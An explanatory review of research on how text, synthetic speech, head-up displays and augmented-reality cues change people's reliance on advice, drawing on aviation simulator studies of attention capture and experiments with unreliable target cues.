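# How the delivery channel and the voice of AI advice change people's reliance on it

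## What it means to rely on advice well, and how a channel could change it

Software advises people on which road to take, which flight to book and whether a symptom needs a doctor. The delivery channel is the way this advice reaches them. It is often text on a screen, but it can also be speech, usually in a synthetic voice generated from text, or a symbol on a head-up or head-mounted display. A head-up display is transparent and places information in a pilot's or driver's forward view. A head-mounted display is worn, like a helmet visor or augmented-reality glasses. Psychologists, engineers and researchers in human-computer interaction have asked whether the channel affects how likely people are to notice, believe and act on the same advice.

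The question is more pressing now that some of the fastest-selling devices have no screen. Smart glasses without displays have to answer mostly by voice, and their shipments rose 110% year over year in the first half of 2025 and 139% in the second half, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026). International Data Corporation expects annual shipments of these glasses to roughly double between 2026 and 2030, and shipments of see-through glasses that overlay information on the scene to roughly quadruple. Shipment figures don't measure how much people use the glasses.

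### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

In this literature, trust is the belief that a source will be right or helpful, and reliance is acting on its advice. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people for ratings, but they can measure reliance only by watching what people choose.

The distinction between trust and reliance goes back at least to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review whose definition of trust many later papers adopt. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape actions, but any of these steps can fail. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes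 more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a system without trusting it much, for example to save time or reduce their workload, two reasons for reliance listed in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

The strength of the link between trusting AI advice and relying on it varies a good deal from study to study. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, ratings of trust correlated only moderately with following the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425), so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. The same paper reports negative correlations within each of its three conditions, which are hard to reconcile with the pooled figure. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI answers but relied on them heavily anyway. By contrast, Srinivasan and Thomason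 (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found a strong link among medical doctors working with a simulated diagnostic assistant. The doctors accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

So trust matters, but it is a poor stand-in for behaviour. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with a text chatbot and learned the correct answer after each conversation. One group's chatbot argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations, and these students rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, against 4.1 for a chatbot that had always been right. Yet when it argued against their own first answer in the fifth conversation, 61% switched to its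 answer. Some of that was guesswork, because the fifth question was one the student had felt least sure about, and the researchers estimated that chance alone would produce about 40% switching. The excess over chance was still statistically significant, and a reader who saw only the ratings would not have expected it.

### Following right advice and following wrong advice

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost whatever benefit the controllers could have brought.

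Discernment combines the two failures in one number. It is the rate at which people follow right advice minus the rate at which they follow wrong advice, so someone who follows everything and someone who follows nothing both score zero. Misinformation researchers do the same subtraction with ratings. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis of 67 articles with 194,438 participants, subtracted the mean accuracy rating of false headlines from that of true ones, and measured the general tendency to doubt separately. Participants doubted headlines more overall in studies that showed them with pictures than in studies that showed them without, but there was no detectable difference in discernment. A single score for belief would not have distinguished these two results. The comparison is loose, because it is between different studies with different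 participants.

Calibration is the match between how much people trust or rely on a source and how often it is right. Good calibration does not guarantee discernment. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a system makes ten recommendations and seven are right. One person follows the seven right ones and rejects the rest, so all ten decisions come out right. Another person also follows seven, matching the system's accuracy, but these include all three wrong ones, so only four decisions come out right. Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" for following a system more often than it is right, and they note that other researchers apply the word to single decisions. The single-decision sense is more useful for comparing channels, because neither person over-relies in the aggregate sense.

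Credibility ratings alone cannot show whether people rely on advice too much or too little. In an invented example, listeners rate a spoken answer 5.5 out of 7 for credibility (how believable it seems) and readers rate the same answer 4.8. These ratings don't show whether the listeners would act on the answer more often. They also don't show whether the listeners trust it too much, because a 5.5 on a seven-point scale does not convert into a percentage of right answers. If the source is nearly always right, the readers may trust it too little. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of AI-mediated financial advice, therefore urges researchers to measure trust and reliance separately and, where possible, to observe whether people accept, reject or verify what they hear.

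A study that observes people's behaviour also needs to include both right and wrong advice. If all the advice is right, over-reliance cannot appear, and a channel that made people follow anything would score best. Blanket refusal looks like good judgement if all the advice is wrong. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a review of training against false news, raises the same concern that an intervention may simply lower belief in everything, including true items.

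People can agree with advice without relying on it. Someone who would have picked option B anyway, and then hears "B", has not relied on the advice. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 addressed this by asking people for their own answer before showing the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason did the same and counted only the cases where that answer differed from the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may then stick to their first answer, and that many real decisions include no such step. A simpler method for comparing channels is to randomly assign people to hear or read the same advice on the same questions. Coincidental agreement should then be equally common in both groups, and any difference in how often they follow the advice, beyond sampling error, comes from the channel.

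### What a change in following does to accuracy

Take a task with two options, one of them right, and a person who takes the other option whenever they reject the advice. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, F_right the rate at which the person follows right advice, and F_wrong the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Then

accuracy = *p* × F_right + (1 − *p*) × (1 − F_wrong)

The term with *p* counts right advice that the person follows, and the term with 1 − *p* counts wrong advice that they reject. F_wrong is the rate of over-reliance, 1 − F_right is the rate of under-reliance, and F_right − F_wrong is discernment. Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overrides.

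The numbers below are invented. In this example, a new channel makes people follow both correct and incorrect advice more often, with a somewhat larger increase for incorrect advice.

| Invented example | Old channel | New channel |
|---|---|---|
| F_right | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| F_wrong | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Discernment | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy if 80% of advice is right | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy if 60% of advice is right | 0.66 | 0.66 |
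| Accuracy if 50% of advice is right | 0.65 | 0.625 |

People have become worse at telling good advice from bad, but with a good adviser they still make better decisions. The change in accuracy is *p* × 0.10 − (1 − *p*) × 0.15, which is zero at *p* = 0.6. When both rates rise, the break-even share is the rise in F_wrong divided by the sum of the two rises. Following advice more often improves accuracy above that share and reduces it below. At *p* = 0.5, accuracy is one half plus half of discernment, so it depends only on discernment.

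Schoeffer and colleagues prove a related result about someone who cannot tell right from wrong advice at all. As long as the system does better than chance, that person's expected accuracy rises linearly the more they follow it, but never exceeds the system's own. In the invented example, following all the advice would give an accuracy of 0.80 at *p* = 0.8, better than with either channel, and 0.50 at *p* = 0.5, worse than with both. Whether a more persuasive channel helps therefore depends on how good the advice is, which the person receiving it usually does not know.

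The formula makes several important simplifications. It assumes that someone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer, which may not happen when there are more than two options. Srinivasan and Thomason's doctors chose among four diagnoses, so a doctor who rejected a misdiagnosis still had three left, two of them wrong. The rates at which people follow advice may also change as they learn how good the source is, so a break-even computed from one experiment may not hold a month later. The formula also counts every mistake equally, whether it wastes an evening or kills someone. Finally, it does not apply to questions with no single right answer, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) says include personal and moral ones, though one can still ask whether a channel makes people follow advice on them more.

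### How a channel could act

Most basically, a channel can change what people pay attention to. Advice that nobody notices has no effect, and some channels are harder to miss than others. People can see a symbol in the forward view without looking down at an instrument panel, and they can hear a spoken warning while their eyes are busy. But advice also takes attention away from other things. A marker over one part of a scene draws the eye there whether or not the marker is right, which can raise both F_right and F_wrong. It can also make people miss events in plain view that the advice never mentioned, which researchers call attention capture or cognitive tunnelling. F_right and F_wrong don't count these misses, so an experimenter has to measure them separately.

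Channels also differ in how easily people can review and compare advice. A reader can reread a sentence, set two options side by side, notice a "probably" missed the first time, or look up where a claim came from. Speech is gone once it is heard, so a listener cannot skim and has to remember the early options while hearing the later ones. Because checking takes more effort, people will presumably do less of it and miss errors that a second look would have caught. If so, speech should raise F_wrong in particular. It could also lower F_right, if listeners lose track of good advice before they can use it.

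A voice also carries signs of age, sex, region, mood and confidence, and people are used to responding to such signs. They may treat a machine as politely as they would a person, hesitate to contradict it, or credit it with understanding because it sounds as though it understands. Ascribing human traits to a machine is called anthropomorphism, and the broader claim that people apply social rules to computers is called social-response theory. These responses don't depend on whether a particular piece of advice is correct, so one would expect them to move the rates of following correct and incorrect advice in the same direction and leave discernment roughly unchanged. Both rates could fall if the voice sounds low-quality or strange.

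In practice the routes overlap. Spoken and written answers differ in how they catch attention, how easily people can check them and how much they resemble a person talking, so an experiment that only swaps text for speech can find an effect without showing which difference caused it. Designers also tend to shorten spoken answers, so the advice itself changes along with the channel.

How much easier a screen makes it to check advice depends on what the screen shows. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. Of the chatbot answers, 31.9% appealed to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The saved logs may be missing some source panels that users saw, so the real share of answers with sources users could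 check is probably higher. Even so, an experiment that compares speech with a carefully sourced page may be using a kind of page that chatbot users seldom get.

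## Pilots reading a head-up display who missed an aircraft on the runway

Much of the research on attention capture, in which people miss events in plain view, comes from aviation. Since the 1950s, some pilots have flown with symbols laid over their view outside the cockpit.

### What the display shows and why airlines adopted it

*Issues and Knowledge Concerning the Use of Head-Up Displays in Air Transports* (Zuschlag and Hayashi, 2003), a research review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the typical airliner installation. A projector above the pilot's head throws an image onto a combiner, a glass panel that reflects the colour of the image and lets other light through. The optics make the light rays parallel, so the symbols and the distant runway appear in focus together. The pilot sees airspeed, altitude, heading, an artificial horizon, and a flight path marker, a small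 symbol that shows the aircraft's direction of travel. To land, the pilot steers until the marker lies on the end of the runway. Researchers call a symbol conformal if it lines up with the thing it stands for, as the horizon line and the marker do. An airspeed readout is not conformal, because nothing outside corresponds to it.

The first head-up displays were gunsights for warplanes. Civil aviation adopted them for landing in the 1980s. With conventional instruments, a landing pilot has to look down at the panel, look up for the runway and refocus each time. With the display, pilots could fly approaches by hand so precisely that by 1989 regulators allowed them to land in visibility that had previously required a triple-redundant automatic landing system, which few aircraft had. Airlines saved money because fewer flights were delayed or diverted. *Safety at Eye Level* (Lacagnina, 2010) reported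 a Flight Safety Foundation analysis of nearly 1,000 accidents to transport aircraft, which concluded that head-up guidance might have prevented more than a third of them.

### The blocked runway in the 727 simulator

In the NASA report *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, Fischer, Haines and Price (1980) tested how well pilots notice things they don't expect. Eight airline pilots flew 18 approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments in a fixed-base Boeing 727 simulator, in low visibility, turbulence and wind shear. On some approaches, a wide-body jet was on the runway, apparently taxiing into position for take-off.

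The pilots took 4.13 seconds on average to respond to the obstacle with the head-up display and 1.75 seconds without it. Two of them never saw the obstacle when using the display. Yet in every condition they held the correct path better with the display, both vertically and from side to side, so measuring only flying precision would have made the display look like an improvement.

The result became famous, but it rests on very little data. Long (1994), in *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention*, a master's thesis at the University of Illinois, points out that an experimenter had drawn two pilots' attention to the obstacle. That left four usable trials with the head-up display and two without. The comparison was also unfair, as Fischer and colleagues recognised, because the head-up display used a modern, integrated format while the panel had conventional instruments.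 Late in the approach, the head-up symbols gave pilots their most accurate guidance, whereas pilots using the panel got theirs by looking outside, so they had reason to look at the runway sooner.

Some evidence from real flying suggests that symbols on a head-up display can hide an obstacle. Wickens and Ververs (1998), in *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays*, mention a military mishap in which a pilot failed to detect a barrier on a runway. Investigators named the head-up display, which was too bright and too crowded with symbols, as a contributing factor. A single accident can't show how often this happens, or what the pilot would have seen without the display.

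### The same symbols in two places

In his own experiment, Long removed the unfairness by showing pilots the same symbols at the same optical distance, either over the runway scene or 13 degrees below it. He and his supervisor, Christopher Wickens, published it in 1995, and later papers cite it as Wickens and Long. Thirty-two licensed pilots, with 70 to 4,250 flying hours, each flew 36 simulated approaches through cloud over two days. Each pilot flew half the approaches with the symbols head-up and half with them head-down. For half the pilots, the symbols included an outline of the runway that lay over the runway in the scene when head-up. The other pilots had conventional needles.

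On the last approach, a wide-body jet taxied onto the runway, in plain view once the pilot's aircraft came out of the cloud. Long measured the time each pilot took to push the throttle to full power and raise the nose. Because a pilot can be surprised only once, he had to compare different pilots. He excluded seven of the 32 because one had taken part in an earlier study with the same trick and six said they had seen the jet and deliberately waited to find out whether it would take off in time.

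| What Long measured | Better position | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the path before the runway appeared | Head-up | p < 0.0001 |
| Keeping to the path afterwards, with the runway outline | Head-up | p < 0.004 |
| Keeping to the path afterwards, with needles | No detectable difference | p < 0.56 |
| Holding airspeed after the runway appeared | Head-down | p < 0.03 |
| Reporting the runway in sight | Head-up, marginally | p < 0.08 |
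| Responding to the jet on the runway | Head-down | p < 0.04 |

The position of the symbols was therefore enough to produce the delay, even without an old-fashioned panel. The data don't establish Long's claim that the delay was worse with the needles than with the runway outline. A direct test of whether the two delays differed gave p < 0.27, although the delay was close to significant for the needles alone (p < 0.06) and far from it for the outline alone (p < 0.47).

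The experiment isolates the effect of expectation. The pilots were expecting the runway to appear, and the head-up position, if anything, helped them see it, but they were not expecting the jet. Long describes an earlier experiment, by Larish and Wickens in 1991, that found the same pattern with the instruments themselves. Pilots responded faster head-up to a master warning light but more slowly to an unexpected wind-shear warning. A follow-up in a more realistic simulator did not reproduce a reliable delay for the blocked runway. Pilots took about 22 seconds head-up and 16 head-down, times so long that they may have been unsure what the obstacle required them to do.

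Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, pooled all the studies they could find that compared equivalent information shown head-up and head-down. Head-up displays were better for most tasks. They were worse for detecting events on final approach, but only when the events were entirely unexpected. In Wickens and Ververs's simulations of cruising flight, pilots knew that other aircraft would keep appearing, and they spotted them better with the symbols head-up.

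It is less clear whether the delay is as large in a real cockpit. Richard Newman, whose company had tested a head-up display in a Beechcraft King Air for the Federal Aviation Administration, told Long that when two-pilot crews flew real approaches, some with an aircraft on the runway, the pilot with the display noticed the aircraft sooner than the other pilot. The details were proprietary, and the two pilots may not have been doing the same job. Still, Long thought a simulator might exaggerate the problem because it draws both the symbols and the outside world in computer graphics, which could make them harder to tell apart than green symbols and a real runway.

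### Why attention stays with the symbols

The usual explanation is that people see things that move together, share a colour or lie in the same plane as belonging together, and attend to one such group at a time. Head-up symbols stay still while the ground streams past, are bright green, and stand upright while the runway recedes, so the pilot sees them as one object or group and the world outside as another. A pilot who is reading the symbols has to shift attention to the scene before taking in what is there, even though the eyes already point at it, and the shift takes time.

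McCann, Foyle and Johnston (1993), in *Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays*, measured how long people took to shift attention between a head-up display and the runway. Twenty students watched a simple animated approach with a head-up display drawn over it. Three letters appeared on either the display or the runway. "IFR" (instrument flight rules) meant that the student should look for a stop sign or a diamond among the shapes on the display, and "VFR" (visual flight rules) meant looking among the shapes on the runway. Students then pressed the key that matched the shape they found. When the target was on the runway, they were 148 milliseconds slower if they had read the letters on the display than if they had read them on the runway. When the target was on the display, they were 63 milliseconds slower if they had read the letters on the runway.

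The experiment also tested whether people process the group they are not attending to. Each group of shapes always contained a stop sign or a diamond, so the shape in the irrelevant group could match or conflict with the right answer. When students had to switch groups, a conflicting shape slowed their responses by 33 milliseconds. When the letters and the target were in the same group, a conflicting shape in the other group had almost no effect, as though the students had ignored it. The difference between the two conditions just missed statistical significance for response times but was significant for errors.

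A seventh of a second is much shorter than the 2.4-second gap in the 727 simulator. McCann and colleagues argue that their figure understates the delay in a cockpit, because the students were not flying and knew they would have to switch attention on half the trials. That is fair, but most of the delay probably comes before the switch, while nothing prompts the pilot to make it. Stokes and Wickens suggested in 1988, in a passage Long quotes, that a pilot looking down at a panel knows the world is out of sight and so looks up on a fairly strict routine. When the symbols are head-up, the world stays in sight and the routine can lapse. Larish and Wickens added that people may need stronger evidence before they respond to something they consider unlikely.

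Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir (2005) tested the grouping step more directly in *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling*. They found that moving together is enough to make people attend to separate elements of a display as one object. The effect also depended on how people chose to focus, which suggests that training might change it. Attending to one object worked mainly by suppressing the rest, which fits the students' indifference to the conflicting shapes.

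A rival explanation, which Roscoe argued for in 1987, is that head-up displays draw the pilot's focus inwards, so the distant scene blurs. But Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001), in *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology*, cite two studies in which people failed to use the symbols and the scene together on an ordinary flat screen, where both required the same focus.

### Moving the symbols away, or fixing them to the ground

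If the trouble comes from laying one group over another, a designer can separate them. Foyle and colleagues had 32 men fly a simulated aircraft along a winding line of ground markers while holding an altitude of 100 feet. Green digits showing the altitude appeared directly over the path, about 8 degrees above it, about 15 degrees away in an upper or lower corner, or not at all. The digits improved altitude control about equally in every position. The men followed the path worse than they did without digits only when the digits were directly over it, and the evidence for that difference was weak (two-sided p = 0.08). The evidence that they followed it worse with the digits there than in the other three positions was much stronger.

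Oddly, people combined the two sources better when they had to move their eyes. Foyle and colleagues suggest that the eye movement makes people aware of what they are attending to, so they remember to look back. Their design also does not rule out the possibility that the digits hid part of the path. Zuschlag and Hayashi mention that operational experts think pilots can avoid tunnel vision by learning to scan properly.

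David Foyle's group at NASA also tried the opposite remedy, making the symbols part of the scene. McCann and colleagues had proposed showing airspeed on virtual billboards that would seem to stand on the ground and slide past as the aircraft flew, with the motion and perspective of real objects. McCann and Foyle (1995), in *Scene-linked Symbology to Improve Situation Awareness*, called this approach scene-linked symbology. It goes further than ordinary conformal symbols such as a pitch scale, whose lines match real angles above and below the horizon but still slide over the ground as the aircraft moves.

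*Performance Benefits with Scene-Linked HUD Symbology* (Levy, Foyle and McCann, 1998) describes a test in which people again followed ground markers while holding an altitude. They did this more accurately with a scene-linked altitude indicator than with one in a fixed place on the display. One explanation is that they could attend to the indicator and the path together. However, they knew they needed both the altitude and the path, and had both in front of them throughout. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a pilot would notice a jet that nobody had mentioned.

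Zuschlag and Hayashi were cautious about every remedy. By 2003 nobody had compared scene-linked symbols with other conformal ones, so it was unclear whether matching the scene's motion was what mattered. They judged the evidence too limited even for interim guidelines, and advised certifiers only to be wary of crowded, non-conformal displays, especially below the horizon during landing. They also thought it would be difficult to certify displays against attention capture, because test pilots who know the procedure are hard to surprise.

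### Helmet displays and overlays on the ground

A helmet display shows symbols wherever the pilot looks, and some of them require the pilot to aim with the head. In *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task*, Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024) put 18 military pilots in a simulator dome, with projected symbols in place of a helmet display. The pilots had to keep the wings level against disturbances while flying in cloud, using only a projected horizon line. In some runs they also had to keep a moving cross inside a circle that followed their head. The circle was either 30 degrees wide, which made the task almost effortless, or 1.5 degrees wide, as in weapon aiming.

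The researchers counted roll-reversal errors, in which a pilot pushes the stick the wrong way and steepens the bank that needs correcting. Averaged over the phases of mild and strong disturbance, the pilots made 2.8 of these errors with no aiming task, 3.9 with the large circle and 4.9 with the small one. They also strayed further from level when they had to aim. The large circle made their flying worse even though they kept the cross inside it practically all the time. Extra symbols had no significant effect on either task.

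This result extends the runway finding from rare surprises to a task that pilots performed continuously and knew was important. It is weaker evidence about the channel itself, because the horizon line was projected too, there was no scenery, and no group did the aiming task on a separate screen. Part of the drop in performance may therefore be what any second task would cause.

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits*, pooled 82 effects from 17 studies comparing overlaid displays, such as headsets, with separate ones, such as tablets. When people had to combine the displayed information with something in the world, they were faster with the overlay and no less accurate. When they had to concentrate on one source, they were more accurate with separate displays. The overlay is therefore probably better for someone matching a diagram to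 a machine. Noticing an aircraft on the runway is not quite like either task, because the pilot has not been told that there is anything to look for.

### When the guidance itself was wrong

On the approaches with a blocked runway, the symbols showed speed, height and path accurately, and the pilots followed them well. But no symbol indicated whether the runway was clear, and some pilots stopped checking. The rates at which people follow right and wrong advice don't measure this kind of lapse.

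The same experiments also included approaches with false guidance. Fischer and colleagues shifted the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline, so that pilots who followed the symbols came out of the cloud to one side of the runway. According to Long, seven of the eight pilots said they then stopped using the display, steered by what they saw outside and made the large correction needed to land. Boucek, an engineer who ran a nearly identical test in 1983, also concluded that pilots responded quickly to the real world once they could see it. Long offset the guidance by 200 feet on 12 of his 36 approaches and detected no difference between head-up and head-down displays in how soon pilots corrected, although his measure was noisy.

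So the pilots did not believe the display over their own eyes, at least when the display was easy to doubt. Long's pilots had read beforehand that the beam might be faulty, and once the runway appeared, it plainly contradicted the symbols. Target cues that are sometimes wrong, in helmet displays and augmented-reality headsets, are a harder test, because a false marker over one part of a cluttered scene may look plausible until the person searches the rest.

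## Target cues in helmet displays and augmented-reality headsets that are sometimes wrong

A helmet display or headset can mark objects in the scene. For example, software can classify a shape in a camera image as a tank and draw an arrow that keeps pointing to it as the soldier's head turns. To check the arrow, the soldier has to do some of the searching it was meant to save.

### Camouflaged targets and unreliable cues

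Christopher Wickens, who had supervised Long's runway experiment, studied these cues with Michelle Yeh at the University of Illinois. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) reports an experiment in which 16 people searched terrain for hidden tanks, soldiers, land mines and nuclear devices. Arrows pointed to half of the targets. They helped people find expected targets but drew attention away from the nuclear devices, which were rarer, had no arrow and took priority over the other targets.

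Yeh and Wickens then made some of the cues wrong. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel searched the ground for camouflaged targets from a simulated unmanned aircraft, and some of the targets were cued. The cues were right either every time or 75% of the time, and the terrain came in a plainer and a more realistic version. Half of the participants steered the aircraft, while the others watched a route that someone else had steered, according to an earlier account of the same work, *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000).

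The cues again helped with expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were right only 75% of the time. Participants still accepted a wrongly cued object as the target 40% of the time, according to *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024), a dissertation that reviews this work.

An unreliable cue therefore helped people less in finding the target it pointed to, but also did less to make them miss other things. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, the dissertation behind the experiment, found that people noticed an unexpected target more often when the cue that appeared with it was only partly reliable. This is probably because people who have seen the arrow fail look harder and at more of the scene, while people who are sure of it go to the object, confirm it and move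 on. Warden suggests that lower trust widens attention in this way. But the result could also occur without any change in trust, because a person who rejects a wrongly cued object has to keep searching and may come across the unexpected target.

Realism had a less direct effect. People relied more on the cues in the more realistic terrain, provided the cues were reliable. Yeh found that realism did not directly change trust, and she attributed its effect to the targets being harder to see in a detailed scene. People who can't see the targets well rely on the cue regardless of how much they trust it. Steering had no direct effect on trust either, but it took up attention, which changed how people performed when the cues were unreliable.

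### The same cue on the helmet and in the hand

*Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) varied the display as well as the cue. Participants searched for hidden targets in the distance while monitoring a second task on either a helmet-mounted or a handheld display. The two experiments examined the tradeoff with a helmet display, which saves users from looking away from the scene but adds clutter to it.

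When the display showed little information, people found cued targets better with the helmet display than with the handheld one, even if the cue pointed only roughly in the right direction. The helmet display brought no benefit for targets without a cue. In the second experiment, the researchers added more information to the display, some of it irrelevant to the search. People then found targets less well with the helmet display than with the handheld one, and the gap grew as they had more data to inspect.

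*Head-Up vs. Head-Down* (Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, 2001), an earlier report of this pair of experiments, found that cues helped overall, with slight losses once they were more than 7.5 degrees off. Less precise cues made people trust the cueing too little, and these people spread their attention more widely on the trials after it had unexpectedly failed. This supports the link between lower trust and wider attention that Yeh's dissertation left open, though people who trusted the cueing too little also gave up some of its help.

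Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) write in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* that people followed wrong cues more often on a helmet display than on a handheld one, and that the helmet cue was better when right and worse when wrong. This claim deserves some caution because they cite the 2001 experiment for it but appear to misdescribe that experiment. They say it had 85% reliable cues and a handheld condition, whereas Yeh and Wickens's own summary gives 75% and no handheld display. They also cite the 2003 paper, which did compare the two displays and is more likely to be the basis for the claim. This comparison bears most directly on the delivery channel, but neither account gives a rate for how often people followed wrong cues on each display.

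### Forty-eight objects in a room

Warden and colleagues report much fuller numbers from their own experiment, although it compares cues within a single headset. They built 48 small objects, each from five toy blocks of varying colour and shape, and placed them on the floor, a table and a shelf in a half-circle around a chair. Fifty-six psychology students wore a HoloLens 2, a see-through augmented-reality headset. On each trial a student studied a picture of one object for five seconds, searched the room for it, looked straight at it and pressed a button.

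The students searched without help and with three different cues. An arrow turned as the student's head moved so that it always pointed towards the target. A small map, fixed on the display, showed all the objects from above with a yellow box around the target. The third cue was the picture of the target, which stayed in view throughout the search but did not show where the target was.

The cues were always right for half of the students and wrong on 17% of trials for the others. The researchers had warned the second group that the cues might be unreliable. On the wrong trials, the researchers had replaced the target with a lookalike that differed from it in two features, such as a colour and a shape, and the arrow or map led to the lookalike. The right response was to select a plain blue block, which meant "not present".

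Students were about ten seconds faster with the arrow than with no cue, and only a little slower with the map than with the arrow. They were slower with the picture than with no cue. All three cues improved accuracy, which was 65% with no cue.

Students chose correctly more often with the arrow than with the picture when the cue was right (89% versus 80%), but less often when it was wrong (13% versus 43%). They accepted the lookalike that the wrong arrow pointed to up to 87% of the time, though some of their wrong answers may have been other objects in the room. Students using the arrow may therefore have barely distinguished the lookalike from the real target. They took longer when the cue was wrong, which suggests they had some doubt, but in most cases they still chose the wrong object.

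The arrow and picture results are less comparable than they look, because the two cues were wrong in different ways. On a "wrong" trial, the arrow pointed to an object that was not the target, whereas the picture still showed the target accurately, but the target was absent. The 43% therefore reflects how well people spot a lookalike while a picture of the target is in view, rather than how well they resist false advice. Each student also had only two wrong trials per cue, so the 13% and the 43% are each based on 56 trials.

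### Why the best cue did the most harm

Warden and colleagues explain the speed of the arrow with a standard model of search. Someone who inspects objects one at a time finds the target, on average, after going through half of them, so

search time = *a* + *nT*/2

where *n* is the number of objects, *T* the time to inspect and reject one, and *a* the time to confirm the target and respond. The researchers put *T* at about 0.4 seconds. With 48 objects that makes 24 inspections and nearly ten seconds, roughly what the arrow saved. With a perfect arrow the expression shrinks to *a* + *T*, because only one object needs a look.

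The arrow removes the inspections that would reveal an error. A student with the picture had to compare it with each object in turn, so checking was the task itself. A student with the arrow could skip to the last step, but had to do it from memory because the picture of the target was gone by then. Human-factors researchers call the general pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. People gain most from the cue that takes over the most work, but they are also least prepared when it fails.

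Warden and colleagues add that the arrow was more realistic, and so more compelling, because it seemed to be part of the world. Their data don't support this well, because students did almost exactly as badly with the map when the cue was wrong, even though the map stayed fixed on the display. Both the arrow and the map gave a location. Testing an arrow with the picture beside it would show how much of the harm came from fading memory and how much from being led to one spot, but this experiment had no such cue.

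Warden combined cues in the three experiments of the 2024 dissertation, in which people searched natural terrain on a 49-inch monitor, in an augmented-reality headset and while moving through a virtual landscape. People searched much faster with two cues at once, such as a general arrow plus a marker on the object, than with one. By the lumberjack principle, two cues should also have caused more errors when wrong, but they did not in the first two experiments. Pooling all three experiments gave a statistically significant but small difference (0.15 standard deviations), so the principle describes a tendency, not a law.

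The same experiments tested again for attention capture. On about one trial in six, the scene contained an uncued explosive device, such as a pipe bomb or a landmine, and participants knew that finding it took priority. In every experiment, people missed the device somewhat more often when the ordinary target was cued, but the pooled difference was not significant (p = 0.14), with a plausible range from one percentage point fewer misses to ten points more. Warden attributes the lack of significance to the small number of these trials. In the monitor experiment, the device was also always close to the ordinary target, so a cue may have drawn people's eyes near it. Yeh and Wickens found a clearer effect with fewer people. Across the two sets of experiments, the evidence that people accept wrong cues is stronger than the evidence that cues make them miss other objects.

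### How accurate a cue has to be

Warden cites work by Wickens and Dixon in 2007 that puts the threshold at 70%, meaning that people do worse with an automated aid than alone if the aid is right less often than that. The block experiment allows a rough check. If people's accuracy with right cues and with wrong cues stayed the same however often the cue was right, overall accuracy would look like this.

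| | Arrow | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the cue was right | 89% | 80% |
| Accuracy when the cue was wrong | 13% | 43% |
| Expected accuracy if 95% of cues are right | 85% | 78% |
| Expected accuracy if 83% of cues are right | 76% | 74% |
| Expected accuracy if 60% of cues are right | 59% | 65% |

On these figures, students do better with the arrow than with unaided search once about 68% of cues are right, which is close to the published threshold, and better than with the picture once about 77% are right. When 83% of cues were right, students using their judgement scored 76%, but they would have scored 83% by always following the arrow. Students whose arrow was never wrong would also have done better by always following it. They scored only 92%, even though the researchers had told them it was never wrong.

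The assumption behind the table is weak, because Yeh and Wickens found that people follow cues less when the cues fail more. A single threshold also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in computer-drawn grassland scenes. Icons marked the tanks, with reliability set at six levels from 25% to 100%. The errors were misses for one group, so some tanks had no icon, and false alarms for the other, so icons appeared over houses.

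Even when the aid put no icon on most of the tanks, people found at least as many as they did unaided, apparently because they searched for longer. But a fairly small number of false alarms made people miss more tanks than they did unaided, even though the aid marked every tank. Compared with people whose aid missed tanks, they were more than four times as likely to miss a tank themselves and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. These effects were worse at longer distances, where a house is harder to tell from a tank.

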